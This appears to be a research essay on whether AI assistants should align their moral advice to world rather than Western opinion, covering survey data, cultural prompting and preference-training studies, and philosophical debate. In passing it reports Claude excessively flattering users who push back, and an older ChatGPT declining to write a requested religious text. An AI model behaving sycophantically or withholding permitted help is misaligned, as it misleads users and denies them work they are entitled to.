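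*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version from 2024, objects that popular opinion would then determine both how much attention a view gets and whether it is treated as true. It recommends that models explicitly separate factual claims from value judgments. This would keep majority opinion from settling factual questions, such as whether gamblers usually lose money. It wouldn't help someone with a good argument for an unpopular moral view, because the model would still give that view only a few words.

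OpenAI has also compared the public's rankings of possible answers with those of a model that applied the *Model Spec*, and the two agreed about 80 percent of the time. Some of that agreement probably came from the model's earlier training on data about human preferences. The figure also covers many principles besides neutrality on moral questions.

Anthropic's stated aim is further from all three rules. *Claude's new constitution* says that Claude should be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". Such an agent could conclude that most people are wrong about something and say so, which the verdict rule would not allow.

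### Eight requests

The table applies the three rules to eight requests. In the second column, "measured" means researchers tested models on the same or a similar matter, and "policy" means the entry is based on what OpenAI's document implies for the request.

| Request | Current models | Verdict rule | Premise rule | Dispute rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an atheist be a good person? | Policy: describe several views, take no side | Probably no, but Chinese opinion could reverse this | Treats faith as part of a good character | Gives religious and secular answers |
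| Our son says he is gay. What should we do? | Measured: most models support equal rights for gay people or decline survey questions about them | No reliable verdict | No reliable assumption | Describes both moral views |
| Should I leave my unhappy marriage? | Measured: advice favors personal choice | Divorce is not wrong | Discusses whether leaving is wise, not whether it is allowed | Gives the case for leaving and for staying |
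| My husband wants me to give up my job. What should I do? | Measured: advice favors her own choice | No known majority | No known assumption | Describes both views of marriage |
| Should I smack my child? | Policy: give the evidence on effects, take no moral side | It isn't necessary | Suggests other kinds of discipline | Says most caregivers don't think it necessary |
| My father forbids the career I want. What should I do? | Measured: advice favors the child's choice | No known majority | No known assumption | Weighs duty to parents against personal choice |
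| Help us plan a night of drinking and betting. | Policy: respect personal tastes | Betting is wrong, no reliable verdict on drinking | Plays down the betting | Plans both |
| I'm having an affair. What should I do? | Measured for relationship advice in general: stress on boundaries and mutual respect | The affair is wrong | Advises how to end it | The affair is wrong |

### Where the answer would become more conservative

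The answers about atheists and betting would change most clearly. If a Swede asked a model with a verdict rule whether an atheist can be good, the model would probably answer that morality requires belief in God. People can mean several things by that claim, so the developer would have to pick one meaning before the model could explain its verdict.

Under the premise rule, belief in God would matter more in conversations that never mention atheists. If a mother asked how to raise an honest daughter, the model might suggest praying together as well as praising her for telling the truth. The suggestion to pray would probably seem normal to parents in Lagos, but it would puzzle many in Stockholm.

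Given a plan for a night of drinking and betting, a model with a verdict rule would disapprove of the casino but not the bar, because opinion on alcohol is almost evenly split. Most people probably don't separate the two this way, but a developer who took the answers one question at a time would get this result.

World opinion, as measured in the 25 countries, is the opposite of the majority view in the 13 Western countries among them on four of the nine weighted questions: gambling, marijuana, abortion, and whether morality requires God. The majority view is the same in both on affairs, divorce and contraception. Homosexuality and alcohol are too close to call worldwide.

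### The parents of a gay son

The worldwide result on homosexuality is so close that a model updated after every survey might condemn homosexuality one year and not the next.

The parents asked what to do, and even a reliable majority opinion would not settle that. People who think homosexuality is wrong can still disagree about whether to argue with a gay son, ignore the subject or hug him. The parents' choice can have serious consequences for their child. *Journeys of Parents with LGBTQ+ Children* (2026) cites studies in which nearly 70 percent of queer youth faced parental rejection of their sexual identity, and reports that some have to leave home. It also describes alarmingly high rates of suicidal thoughts and attempts among LGBTQ+ youth in South Korea.

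OpenAI's policy sets some limits that don't depend on a majority. In its examples, the model refuses to write taunts about a gay pupil. It also agrees to write a paragraph against conversion therapy (attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity), on the grounds that the practice lacks scientific support and is linked to anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts. A model could keep both limits and still describe many religious people's moral objections to homosexuality.

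The son might also ask the model for help before he tells his parents. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) contains a checklist for judging whether such advice respects the person's own pace and takes social and cultural risks into account. An assistant that told a young man in Nigeria to come out to everyone he knows would fail this checklist, because people there can be imprisoned for gay relationships.

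Information about local opinion is therefore useful to a model even if the model's moral judgments should not depend on that opinion. A model's answers need to account for a father's likely fury, whether or not it is justified. The same applies to the woman who wants a divorce in Lagos, because her relatives' reaction will affect where she can live and who can look after the children. Developers could give a model this information without adopting any of the three rules.

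### Where the majority is less conservative than expected

Most adults in the 25 countries do not call divorce unacceptable, so the verdict rule would let a model tell an unhappy wife that she may leave. This is close to what current models already do. In the ten-dilemma audit, one of the two AI judges also scored how much the advice stressed personal autonomy, and the average was about 4.6 out of 5. The average for family orientation was 2.8, slightly below the midpoint of the scale. Jeripity Venkata sums up the tone of the advice on marriage and work with phrases such as "you are not obligated to stay".

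World opinion wouldn't require a model to drop that sentence, but it doesn't support the emphasis on autonomy either. Pew asked whether divorce is acceptable, and someone can accept it in general while thinking that a mother of young children should try for another year. OpenAI's sample reply to a user who asks whether to break up with a boyfriend begins "Only you can decide what's right for you", and the company counts a plain "yes" as a violation of its policy. The sample reply still treats the decision as one person's, and Pew's question doesn't show whether most people would see a divorce that way when it involves children and two families.

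The closest finding to a world majority on smacking is that nearly three quarters of caregivers don't call physical punishment necessary. A model with a verdict rule could say "you don't need to", which might be enough for a tired father who has never thought of an alternative. It could not truthfully say that most of the world considers a smack wrong, because the available surveys cover only beating or whether physical punishment is necessary.

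The requests about the job and the father's ban pose a different problem because the surveys cover neither situation. The closest worldwide figure on working women is that 43 percent of people think men make better business executives. That is less than a majority, and it doesn't address whether a husband may tell his wife to resign. The closest question on parental authority is about obedience in children, not university students.

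A model can't follow the majority view when no majority is known. It would then answer as its training inclines it to, which for these two requests means favoring the individual. Gaps in the surveys would therefore preserve part of the Western lean that the developer was trying to remove.

The strength of that lean is also uncertain. In the audit, the wife writes that she does not want to give up her career. The student, whose parents chose his degree and borrowed money to pay for it, writes that he hates it and feels suffocated. A model that sides with them may be individualist, or it may just be siding with whoever is asking. Researchers could test which by also having the husband and the father ask for advice. If a model told the husband that his wife's job is her own decision, individualist values would be the more likely explanation.

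The student's case shows how a premise rule might work with better data. Nearly all Chinese respondents say that adult children must provide long-term care for their parents. A model that assumed this duty could still help him leave his course, but it would ask how he plans to repay the loan and support his parents when they are old. This advice would also suit many students in Germany.

### What would not change

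The model would answer a request for information about contraceptives the same way under each rule. Evans and colleagues found no country where a majority was against contraception, so the model would still tell a married couple in Delhi how the pill works.

The model would also still judge affairs to be wrong, but the surveys have no question about whether a man who has ended one should tell his wife. A model with any of the three rules would have to work that out from the circumstances, including whether telling her could put someone in danger.

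None of the three rules applies to questions of fact. If most people believed that smacking makes children better behaved, a model could report that belief, but it would have to judge the claim by studies of children.

Medical safety doesn't depend on moral opinion either. Friends planning a night of drinking need to know which medicines are dangerous with alcohol, whatever most people think of drinking. OpenAI tells its models to offer crisis resources to someone who mentions suicide, ideally resources for the user's country. A gay teenager in despair should get the same help from a model that follows Nigerian opinion as from one that follows Swedish opinion.

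### How many conversations would be different

Most conversations with an assistant don't involve any question on which Swedes and Nigerians disagree. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025. Language models classified 308,210 of them, or 44 percent, as requiring subjective judgment. This is a generous upper limit on the number that world opinion could affect, because it includes conversations giving advice on designing software and planning a trip to Italy.

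The researchers then identified the values in Claude's answers, counting any normative consideration that seemed to influence an answer. About 54 percent of the instances were practical or epistemic values, such as efficiency and accuracy. The most common value was helpfulness, which appeared in 23 percent of the subjective conversations. Replacing Western opinion with world opinion would hardly affect these values, because no country's public is known to object to qualities like clarity.

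Some of the rarer values relate more closely to the eight requests. "Healthy boundaries" appeared disproportionately often when users wanted relationship advice. The phrase is common in popular psychology and suggests that a person may limit what others, including her family, ask of her. "Filial piety", the respect and care that children owe their parents, was among the many values that came up only occasionally.

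Another way to estimate the effect is to count how often Claude departed from the user's values. It reframed them in 6.6 percent of the subjective conversations, mildly resisted them in 2.4 percent and strongly resisted them in 3.0 percent. The total is 12 percent of the subjective conversations, or about 5 percent of all conversations. Most of the strong resistance was to requests that probably broke Anthropic's rules, such as hacking, and most of the world would presumably agree with Claude there. Claude supported the user's values in 43 percent of the subjective conversations, and under a verdict rule it would criticize some of those values instead.

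Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyzed about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user. In roughly 6 percent, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these conversations, 27 percent were about health, 26 percent about careers, 12 percent about relationships and 11 percent about personal finance. The rest covered parenting, ethics, spirituality, law and personal development.

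Relationship advice therefore made up about 0.7 percent of all conversations. Adding every other category except health, careers and finance brings the total to about 2 percent, and adding careers brings it to just under 4 percent. Many of these conversations would not change, because people who ask how to request a raise or text a new acquaintance are rarely asking about anything Pew's questions cover. General questions, such as whether an atheist can be good, would add to these totals, since Anthropic did not count them.

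So a verdict or dispute rule might affect about one to four conversations in a hundred, and probably closer to one. For an assistant with ten million conversations a day, one percent would be 100,000. A premise rule could affect more conversations, because assumptions about marriage or religion also shape children's stories, wedding speeches and lesson plans.

These numbers describe Claude's users, who aren't representative of the world's adults or even of all people who use AI. Claude models also did the sorting in both studies. In the earlier one, human reviewers agreed with the values extracted from Claude's answers in nearly 99 percent of cases, but they checked only 80 conversations. Nine tenths of that study's sample came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic has since replaced.

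### Who gains and who is harmed

The verdict rule would help people whose views current models tend to contradict. It follows the world majority even when the national majority disagrees. A Muslim in Germany who considers gambling wrong would get an answer that matches his view, although most Germans don't share it. An unhappy wife in Lagos would hear that divorce isn't wrong, although most Nigerians think it is.

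But a model that followed this rule would tell many people that they are mistaken. It would contradict the four in ten adults in the 25 countries who object to divorce, about a billion people, and the seven in ten Americans who do not consider gambling wrong. It would also tell atheists that they can't be good people. A Swedish atheist may dismiss this, but an Indonesian atheist already hears it from nearly everyone else.

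Every country also has people who disagree with both their own majority and the world's. Seven percent of Indonesians, about 14 million adults, did not call homosexuality unacceptable. If an updated survey found that a clear majority of the world disapproved of homosexuality, a model with a verdict rule would tell these Indonesians that it is unacceptable. It would tell gay people everywhere the same, even in countries where hardly anyone thinks so.

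The premise rule would spare users the lecture, and many would prefer it for that reason. The harm is that they might not notice what the model left out. It is harder to argue with an assistant that lists five ways to repair a marriage and never mentions a lawyer than with one that calls the user's divorce selfish. OpenAI counts selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints as ways of steering a user, and forbids its models to use them to pursue an agenda of their own.

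Users could also sometimes argue the model out of the majority's verdict. Anthropic found that Claude flattered or agreed with users excessively in 18 percent of conversations in which users pushed back, compared with 9 percent of those in which they didn't. Users pushed back most often in conversations about relationships. A confident user could therefore get the model to change its answer, while a more deferential one, who might need a second opinion more, would accept the majority's view. This may be changing, since Claude Opus 4.7 behaved this way half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice. That is usually an improvement, but in a model that followed world opinion, it would also make it harder for users to get an answer that differed from the majority's.

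Under the dispute rule, the model would not condemn anyone's way of life just because most people disapprove of it. It would stop presenting liberal opinions to religious users as common sense, and would not present religious opinions to secular users that way either. But the rule is less helpful to people who want an answer from within their own tradition. Huang and colleagues reproduce an older ChatGPT conversation in which a user asks for proof that currency trading is forbidden in Islam. The assistant explains that some scholars regard it as gambling and others permit it under conditions, and tells him to consult a scholar. He then asks for a text that says it is forbidden and gets much the same answer, whereas a Muslim friend could simply have helped him write it.

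Neutral answers also serve people badly if they have no one else to ask. Some users told Claude they had turned to AI because they couldn't find or afford a professional, and only 22 percent mentioned any other source of support, such as family or friends. A mother whose child has been screaming for an hour gets little help from a list of perspectives on smacking.

In three of the eight requests, someone other than the user has the most to lose. The gay son, the four-year-old and the betrayed wife don't see the answer and can't correct what the user says about them. Under the dispute rule, the son's parents would read a fair summary of the case against him on the day he told them he was gay.

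## Methods for moving a model toward another population's values

A developer who had chosen a rule for the gay son's parents would still have to get a model to follow it. Current models start close to Western opinion. The easiest way to move a model away from it is to change the prompt, and a more thorough way is to train the model further on the answers another population would prefer.

### Changing the language or naming the country

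Cultural prompting means telling a model which country the user or the imagined respondent comes from. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) compared this with changing the language of the prompt. The study put 63 survey questions to ten American, European and Chinese models in the main languages of 11 countries. Some prompts told the model to answer as a human, others as a person of a particular nationality.

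Naming a nationality in the prompt brought the models' answers closer to opinion in that country than changing the prompt's language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the nationality in English. With every kind of prompt, the models still leaned toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

The table shows how much average answers to four justifiability items varied between countries. The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

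| Item | People | Models, local language only | Models, local language and nationality | Models, English and nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Abortion | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Casual sex | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Divorce | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

On homosexuality, naming the nationality in an English prompt reproduces about half of the variation found among people, while changing only the prompt's language reproduces about a sixth. On divorce, naming the nationality in English makes the models' answers more uniform than changing the language does. The measure somewhat exaggerates the models' uniformity because it divides by the mean, which lowers the measured variation for a model that rates an act highly everywhere. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

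Changing the language can also change the question. The German version of the item on casual sex describes frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, while the Arabic version describes sex outside marriage.

Improving a model's language skills doesn't reliably bring it closer to the opinions of people who speak that language. Rystrøm and colleagues compared models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. Google's Gemma models matched local opinion better as their language skills improved, but OpenAI's models did not.

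### GPT-5 and DeepSeek between America and China

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, tested whether prompts could move six models toward Chinese values. They used the psychologist Geert Hofstede's survey, which uses 24 questions to give each country six scores, including one for individualism. A model's distance from a country is the sum of the six differences between their scores. Luther and Brown called a distance of up to 90 "strong alignment" and a distance from 90 to 120 "soft alignment".

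When prompted in English with no country named, DeepSeek-V3 was 68.5 points from the United States and GPT-5 was 76.75. Neither model reached even soft alignment with China under any prompt, but the older GPT-4.1 came within 90 points of China when prompted in Chinese.

The six models' average distance from China was 225 with an English prompt, 191 with a Chinese prompt, and 158 with an English prompt that named China. Even with the prompt that named China, the models were farther from China than they were from the United States without any cultural prompt (109).

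These distances are uncertain, partly because each condition had only 20 completed surveys, the minimum Hofstede recommends. His formulas also add a constant to each score, and Luther and Brown chose constants that fit the scores onto a scale from 0 to 100. *LLMs and Cultural Values* notes that Hofstede's own constants are unpublished, so absolute scores from different studies are not comparable. Other constants could have put GPT-5 closer to China or farther from both countries.

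A second study, *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025), tested cultural prompting on eight models and six countries. The prompting moved seven of the models closer to the intended country, though Japan and China were again difficult.

### Personalizing, role-playing and predicting

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether models answer differently when a user mentions her nationality than when she asks them to think like someone from her country. They put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models for 13 combinations of country and language. One version of the prompt changed only the language. A second added "I am from Egypt" (or another country), a third told the model to answer as if it came from that country, and a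 fourth asked how someone from there would answer.

The researchers used a scale from 0 to 1 to measure the gap between each answer and the spread of answers in the national survey. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the gap compared with the plain English question. A negative number means the prompt widened the gap.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Role play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
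| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

GPT-5.4's gap started at 0.343. Asking for a prediction closed about a fifth of it, while mentioning the user's country closed only 2 percent. The model evidently has some information about national opinion that it doesn't use when a user only says where she is from. These results don't show whether it should, since she may disagree with most people in her country.

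The gap can't shrink to zero on most questions, because the researchers compared a single answer with a whole population. If half of a country chose one end of a scale and half the other, every possible answer would have a gap of 0.5. The remaining gaps therefore partly reflect disagreement among people.

All four models adjusted most easily on religion. They did worse on trust in institutions and on democracy, where countries differ in ways that are harder to guess from their reputations. Prompts helped little for Britain, Canada and the United States because the models were already fairly close to those populations' values.

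In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) used real respondents' answers to the questions behind the cultural map to write a short description of each person. A model then answered other survey questions as each of these people, and the researchers averaged the results for each country. In most cases, this predicted national averages better than giving the model only the country's name, with the largest gains for countries such as Ghana that models usually predict badly.

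The simulated populations still agreed with one another too much. The researchers corrected this by spreading out the predicted answers while keeping their average the same. Their method could help a developer estimate Ghanaian opinion on a question no survey has covered, but it does not by itself change the advice an assistant gives a Ghanaian user.

### Training on survey answers

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, turned survey answers into training data. They kept questions from the Integrated Values Survey about what people should do or value, such as which qualities children should learn, and dropped questions about facts and habits, such as whether elections are fair and how often people attend religious services. This left 41 groups of questions.

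The researchers drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching the population in sex, age and education. For every respondent and question group, a language model wrote five requests for advice. For each request, it also wrote one answer the respondent would probably prefer and one they would probably reject, and a second step expanded both answers. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred answer advises against striking and suggests reporting the danger instead. The researchers report roughly 500,000 examples in total, although 2,000 respondents × 41 question groups × 5 requests would give 410,000.

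They then trained models by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. For each pair of answers, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −ln σ(β × (ln *r*<sub>p</sub> − ln *r*<sub>d</sub>))

Here *r*<sub>p</sub> is the preferred answer's current probability divided by its probability before training, and *r*<sub>d</sub> is the same ratio for the rejected answer. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Lowering the setting β allows the model to move further from its starting point. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.626 with β at 0.1, the value used in the main experiments.

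Agarwal and colleagues made five national models rather than one world model, training a separate add-on for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe on about 18,000 examples each. Each add-on is a small set of extra weights attached to Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is otherwise unchanged.

The researchers tested them on 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a different survey that scores societies on nine dimensions from 1 to 7. Another language model scored the answers. India had the largest improvement, with the average error falling from 1.304 for the untrained model to 0.943, a drop of 27.7 percent. Japan had the smallest, at 15.7 percent. Just telling the model the user's country cut the error by 1.4 to 6.3 percent. Training cut the error by 6 to 7 percent on two Qwen models, which were tested only for Brazil.

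Real survey answers seem to work better than invented examples. With about 5,000 examples, training on Indian respondents' answers reduced the error by 18.1 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for examples based on invented Indian characters.

The researchers also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to judge which of two answers was more typical of their country's values, without telling them which model had written each one. They chose the trained model's answer over the original's an estimated 72 percent of the time in India, 71 percent in Japan and 58 percent in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be due to chance. The researchers had picked dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the improvement would probably be harder to notice in ordinary use. The Indian and Brazilian evaluators were also mostly young men.

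Values that are typical in a country aren't necessarily right, or what a particular user wants. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society values harmony but that they personally put more weight on individual expression. An assistant that matched the country's typical values would have served this person worse.

The training data include arguments that bribery is justifiable, or that men have more right to a job than women, when a respondent held those views. Yet the models' scores on gender equality hardly changed on average. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that earlier safety training limits such changes. If so, this method is least effective on a subject where Western and non-Western publics differ greatly.

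### How training can flatten opinion

The five national models ended up very similar. The average distance between the trained models is 0.089, which is 18 percent of the average distance between the five countries' GLOBE profiles (0.494). Some of the improvement may therefore come from a shift that suits all five countries, not from learning what is particular to each. Scoring the Indian model against Japan's profile, and the Japanese model against India's, would help show how much.

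Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found a stronger effect with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. They trained six models on answers from respondents in 14 countries, then had the models answer as people of various nationalities, ages and classes. Every model matched the real respondents better after training, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But the models' diversity scores, which measure how much answers differ between people from different countries, fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 before training to below 11 after it. The real respondents' score was 37.9.

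That score doesn't measure differences within a country, but another result suggests the models lost those as well as the differences between countries. Real respondents used an average of 3.6 answer options per question. The untrained models used 2.1 to 2.7, and the trained ones 1.1 to 1.7. On a question about trusting people of another nationality, 54 percent of respondents chose "trust somewhat". Nearly all the trained models always chose "do not trust very much", which is never far from anyone's answer on that scale.

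A model can score well at predicting individuals' answers by giving everyone the same answer. Suppose 60 percent of people answer yes to a question, and nothing in their descriptions distinguishes them from the people who answer no. A model that always predicts yes is right 60 percent of the time. A model that predicts yes for a random 60 percent of people is right only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), even though it reproduces the spread of opinion.

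Zhang and colleagues did not test DPO, but its formula creates a similar pressure. If 60 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, the loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of A over B by (0.6/0.4)<sup>1/β</sup>, which is about 58 when β is 0.1. If A and B were equally likely before training, the model would then choose A 98 percent of the time. Short training runs stop before this point but move the model in the same direction.

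Training can also move errors from one group to another. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, trained the Polish model Bielik on the five demographic groups whose answers it matched worst. After less than 15 minutes of training, it matched all five groups better, with a reported 16.8 percent reduction in error. But older Chinese people then replaced older Americans as the groups it matched worst.

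Developers could try to match individual users instead of countries. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) builds a profile of 19 values from a questionnaire, then steers a model toward it through prompts, changes to its internal activity or direct preference optimization (DPO). This would avoid treating a Nigerian nurse in Stockholm as an average Nigerian or an average Swede, but she would have to tell the developer what she values.

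### What developers publish and release

Neither of the two best-known sets of published rules directs models to follow a national majority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* favors neutral accounts of disputed moral questions that include different cultural perspectives. Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude should likewise give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. Claude should also act in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept. This standard is closer to requiring support from every group than to majority rule, because Swedes' objections would matter even though Indians outnumber them.

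Other developers have built models for particular countries or languages. Wedgwood and colleagues included Jais (an Arabic model from Abu Dhabi), Airavata (a Hindi model) and a small version of the Russian YandexGPT in their comparison. When predicting the answers of people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, Jais moved slightly away from them (−0.022), while GPT-5.4 moved closer (0.114). Airavata scored 0.031 for India, against 0.093 for GPT-5.4. But when the user only mentioned being from India, Airavata did better than GPT-5.4.

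The regional models are much smaller than the general ones, so this comparison doesn't show that local training is useless. Agarwal and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that regional models tend to learn a language while keeping American values. Developers often build them to handle the language well, which doesn't require changing the models' moral views.

States and religious groups can also set rules about content. Chinese regulations in force since 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In 2025, the Malaysian company Zetrix AI launched NurAI as a chatbot aligned with Islamic law. Such requirements don't guarantee a match with public opinion. DeepSeek's models gave answers closer to those of American survey respondents than to those of Chinese respondents, and Czolgowski and Iyasele found that the Chinese model Qwen3-4B matched Chinese respondents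 less well than Americans or Poles.

### What training on world opinion would take

None of these experiments trained a model on world opinion weighted by population. Agarwal and colleagues trained on one country at a time, and Zhang and colleagues pooled equal numbers of people from each country.

A developer could adapt the PLURAL method by choosing respondents in proportion to each country's adult population. If the 2,000 respondents represented all the world's adults, about 397 would be Chinese, 357 Indian, 94 American, 43 Nigerian and 3 Swedish. Three people are too few to represent Swedish opinion, so it would be better to keep at least 100 per country and weight each Indian's examples about 122 times as heavily as each Swede's.

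Training would take fairly little computing, since each PLURAL add-on needed only one pass through the data on a single graphics processor. The main technical difficulty would be preserving disagreement. In Pew's 25 countries, 58 percent of adults consider abortion unacceptable. If a model started out evenly split and training reached the lowest possible loss with β at 0.1, the model would call it unacceptable 96 percent of the time. That might suit a developer who wants the model to give the majority's verdict, but one who wants it to report the spread of opinion would do better to train it on the percentages.

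## Moral progress or cultural imperialism

A developer could use the same training methods to move a model toward Nigerian opinion or further toward Swedish opinion, so the methods don't show which change would be an improvement. Defenders of the models' liberal lean think liberal societies have found better answers to some moral questions. Critics compare the models to missionaries and colonial schools that taught children to look down on their parents' customs.

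### The argument from worldwide liberalization

Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, makes an unusually ambitious case for progress. By liberalism he means a broad outlook, according to which people are moral equals, individuals deserve respect, and violence and coercion need a good reason. His argument runs as follows:

1. Over the past few centuries, nearly all societies have moved toward liberal views on many issues, including slavery, torture, war, democracy and votes for women.
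2. These changes fit together and have gone in the same direction for a long time, so they are probably not due to chance.
3. Genes change too slowly to explain them, and a separate economic or political cause for each issue would make the overall pattern a coincidence.
4. If liberal views were true, and people had even a weak ability to recognize moral truths, societies would gradually converge on them, as they have on the age of the Earth.
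5. The best explanation of the trend is therefore that liberal views are true.

Some of the changes are large. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year around 1300 to about 3 today. Slavery was once legal in much of the world and is now illegal in every country.

Huemer's account of moral progress works even if most people don't see moral truths clearly, because reformers only have to be a little less biased than their neighbors, and the next generation can start where they stopped. The English philosopher John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, because he thought atheists would not feel bound by promises and oaths. Later reformers dropped this exception, although most adults in Pew's 25 countries still say that morality requires belief in God.

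Philosophers who deny that moral truths exist independently of human attitudes can answer the third premise by pointing out that the trends influenced one another, since campaigns for racial and sexual equality both appealed to rights. Countries also copied, pressured and conquered one another, and they shared experiences such as the Second World War. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants argues that the campaign against slavery succeeded only once wage labor offered a workable alternative, even though people had known the moral arguments long before.

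Ten matching accounts of a robbery are strong evidence if the witnesses spoke to the police separately, but weak evidence if one of them persuaded the rest. Where empires spread liberal values, agreement is closer to the second case. Huemer could answer that Europeans also spread astronomy, and that this is no reason to doubt astronomy. But an astronomer can show a skeptic measurements, and philosophers disagree about whether ethics has anything comparable.

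Even if the argument works, it supports only part of the models' liberal lean. Huemer's three commitments don't settle whether gambling or abortion is wrong. He suspects that the strong condemnation of adultery is a bias left over from evolution. But Swedes, one of the world's most liberal publics, condemn affairs about as often as adults in the 25 countries as a whole, so if this condemnation is a bias, they still have it.

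### Inclusion, emancipation and women's capabilities

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell defend the idea of moral progress without assuming that moral truths are independent of human attitudes. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they argue that people threatened by disease, hunger or hostile neighbors tend to limit their moral concern to their own group, while people in safer conditions can extend it to outsiders. They see this wider concern as progress, especially where exclusion depended on false beliefs, such as the belief that women can't reason well enough to vote.

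Huemer rejects a similar evolutionary explanation, partly because aristocrats were rich and secure but still oppressed everyone else. Buchanan and Powell could answer that aristocrats lived in fear of rebellion and rival families, and that safety makes inclusion possible but does not guarantee it.

Buchanan and Powell also count it as progress when people stop condemning behavior that was never wrong, such as sex before marriage. The people who told Pew that divorce is "not a moral issue" may have made this kind of change. But the Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021) points out that calling a change progress requires a standard for what is better. Inclusion doesn't settle every dispute, since opponents of abortion say they are extending moral concern to the fetus, while supporters of legal abortion say they are treating women as full equals.

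In *Freedom Rising* (2013), Christian Welzel argues that the desire to control one's own life is universal, and that people give it more weight as they become richer and more secure. If so, liberal values can spread without anyone imposing them. *Emancipating Sexuality* reports that World Values Survey data showed rising support for these values, including in the 2011 to 2014 wave. However, something isn't right just because people want it when they become richer. For example, richer people also tend to eat more meat, and few philosophers would count that as moral progress.

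Martha Nussbaum responds most directly to the objection that universal values disrespect culture. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she argues that every person should have certain capabilities, such as being able to stay healthy, move about safely, and plan her own life. A capability is an opportunity that no one is obliged to use, so a woman may choose a traditional marriage as long as she has a real chance to leave.

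One of her examples is Vasanti, an Indian woman who left a husband who drank, gambled and beat her. Vasanti later got a loan from a women's organization. Women like her are part of Indian culture too, so a rule that protects "Indian values" by keeping wives at home takes sides in a dispute among Indians.

Nussbaum adds that people can learn to want only what they can get, so a woman's acceptance of her situation doesn't prove that it is fair. Critics worry that this argument lets outsiders dismiss any woman who defends tradition. That worry is reasonable if outsiders decide for her, but less so if they give her information and options. An assistant that followed Nussbaum would tell the unhappy wife in Lagos how she could leave her marriage, without telling her that she should.

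### The case against spreading liberal values

While the United Nations was drafting a declaration of human rights in 1947, the American Anthropological Association's executive board sent it a warning, written mainly by the anthropologist Melville Herskovits. The argument was roughly this:

1. People develop as individuals through their culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultures.
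2. Science has found no way to rank cultures as better or worse.
3. Moral standards are relative to the culture they come from.
4. A declaration based on the standards of Western Europe and America therefore can't apply to all of humanity.

Herskovits had good reason to be suspicious, because European governments had long justified conquest by claiming to civilize other peoples. But the second premise proves little. Scientific measurement can't show that torture is wrong either, and few people conclude from this that torture might be acceptable.

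The third premise also undermines the first. If moral standards hold only within a culture, then so does the duty to respect other cultures. An empire whose people admired conquest would do nothing wrong by its own standards if it conquered its neighbors. The British philosopher Bernard Williams made this objection in *Morality* (1972). He noted that relativists often treat tolerance as the one value that isn't relative. In 1999 the association adopted a new declaration that supported human rights.

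A more careful relativist can avoid the contradiction. David Wong argues in *Natural Moralities* (2006) that there is more than one true morality, but that any adequate morality has to help people cooperate. He also recommends accommodation, or trying to live peacefully with people whose moral views differ. Accommodation gives those who accept it a reason for restraint, but not one that binds everyone.

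Critics of imperialism can argue, without relying on relativism, that it is wrong everywhere for the powerful to impose their way of life on the weak. This argument is stronger than the relativist one, but its premise is close to the liberal opposition to coercion. Huemer lists the end of the European empires among his examples of liberal progress.

### Asian values and Sen's reply

In the 1990s, Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Mahathir Mohamad of Malaysia argued that Asian societies put family, order and duty before individual freedom. They also claimed that strong government had helped their countries escape poverty, and that the West had no right to demand a different system. In the Bangkok Declaration of 1993, Asian governments accepted that human rights are universal but said that countries' histories, cultures and religions matter in applying them.

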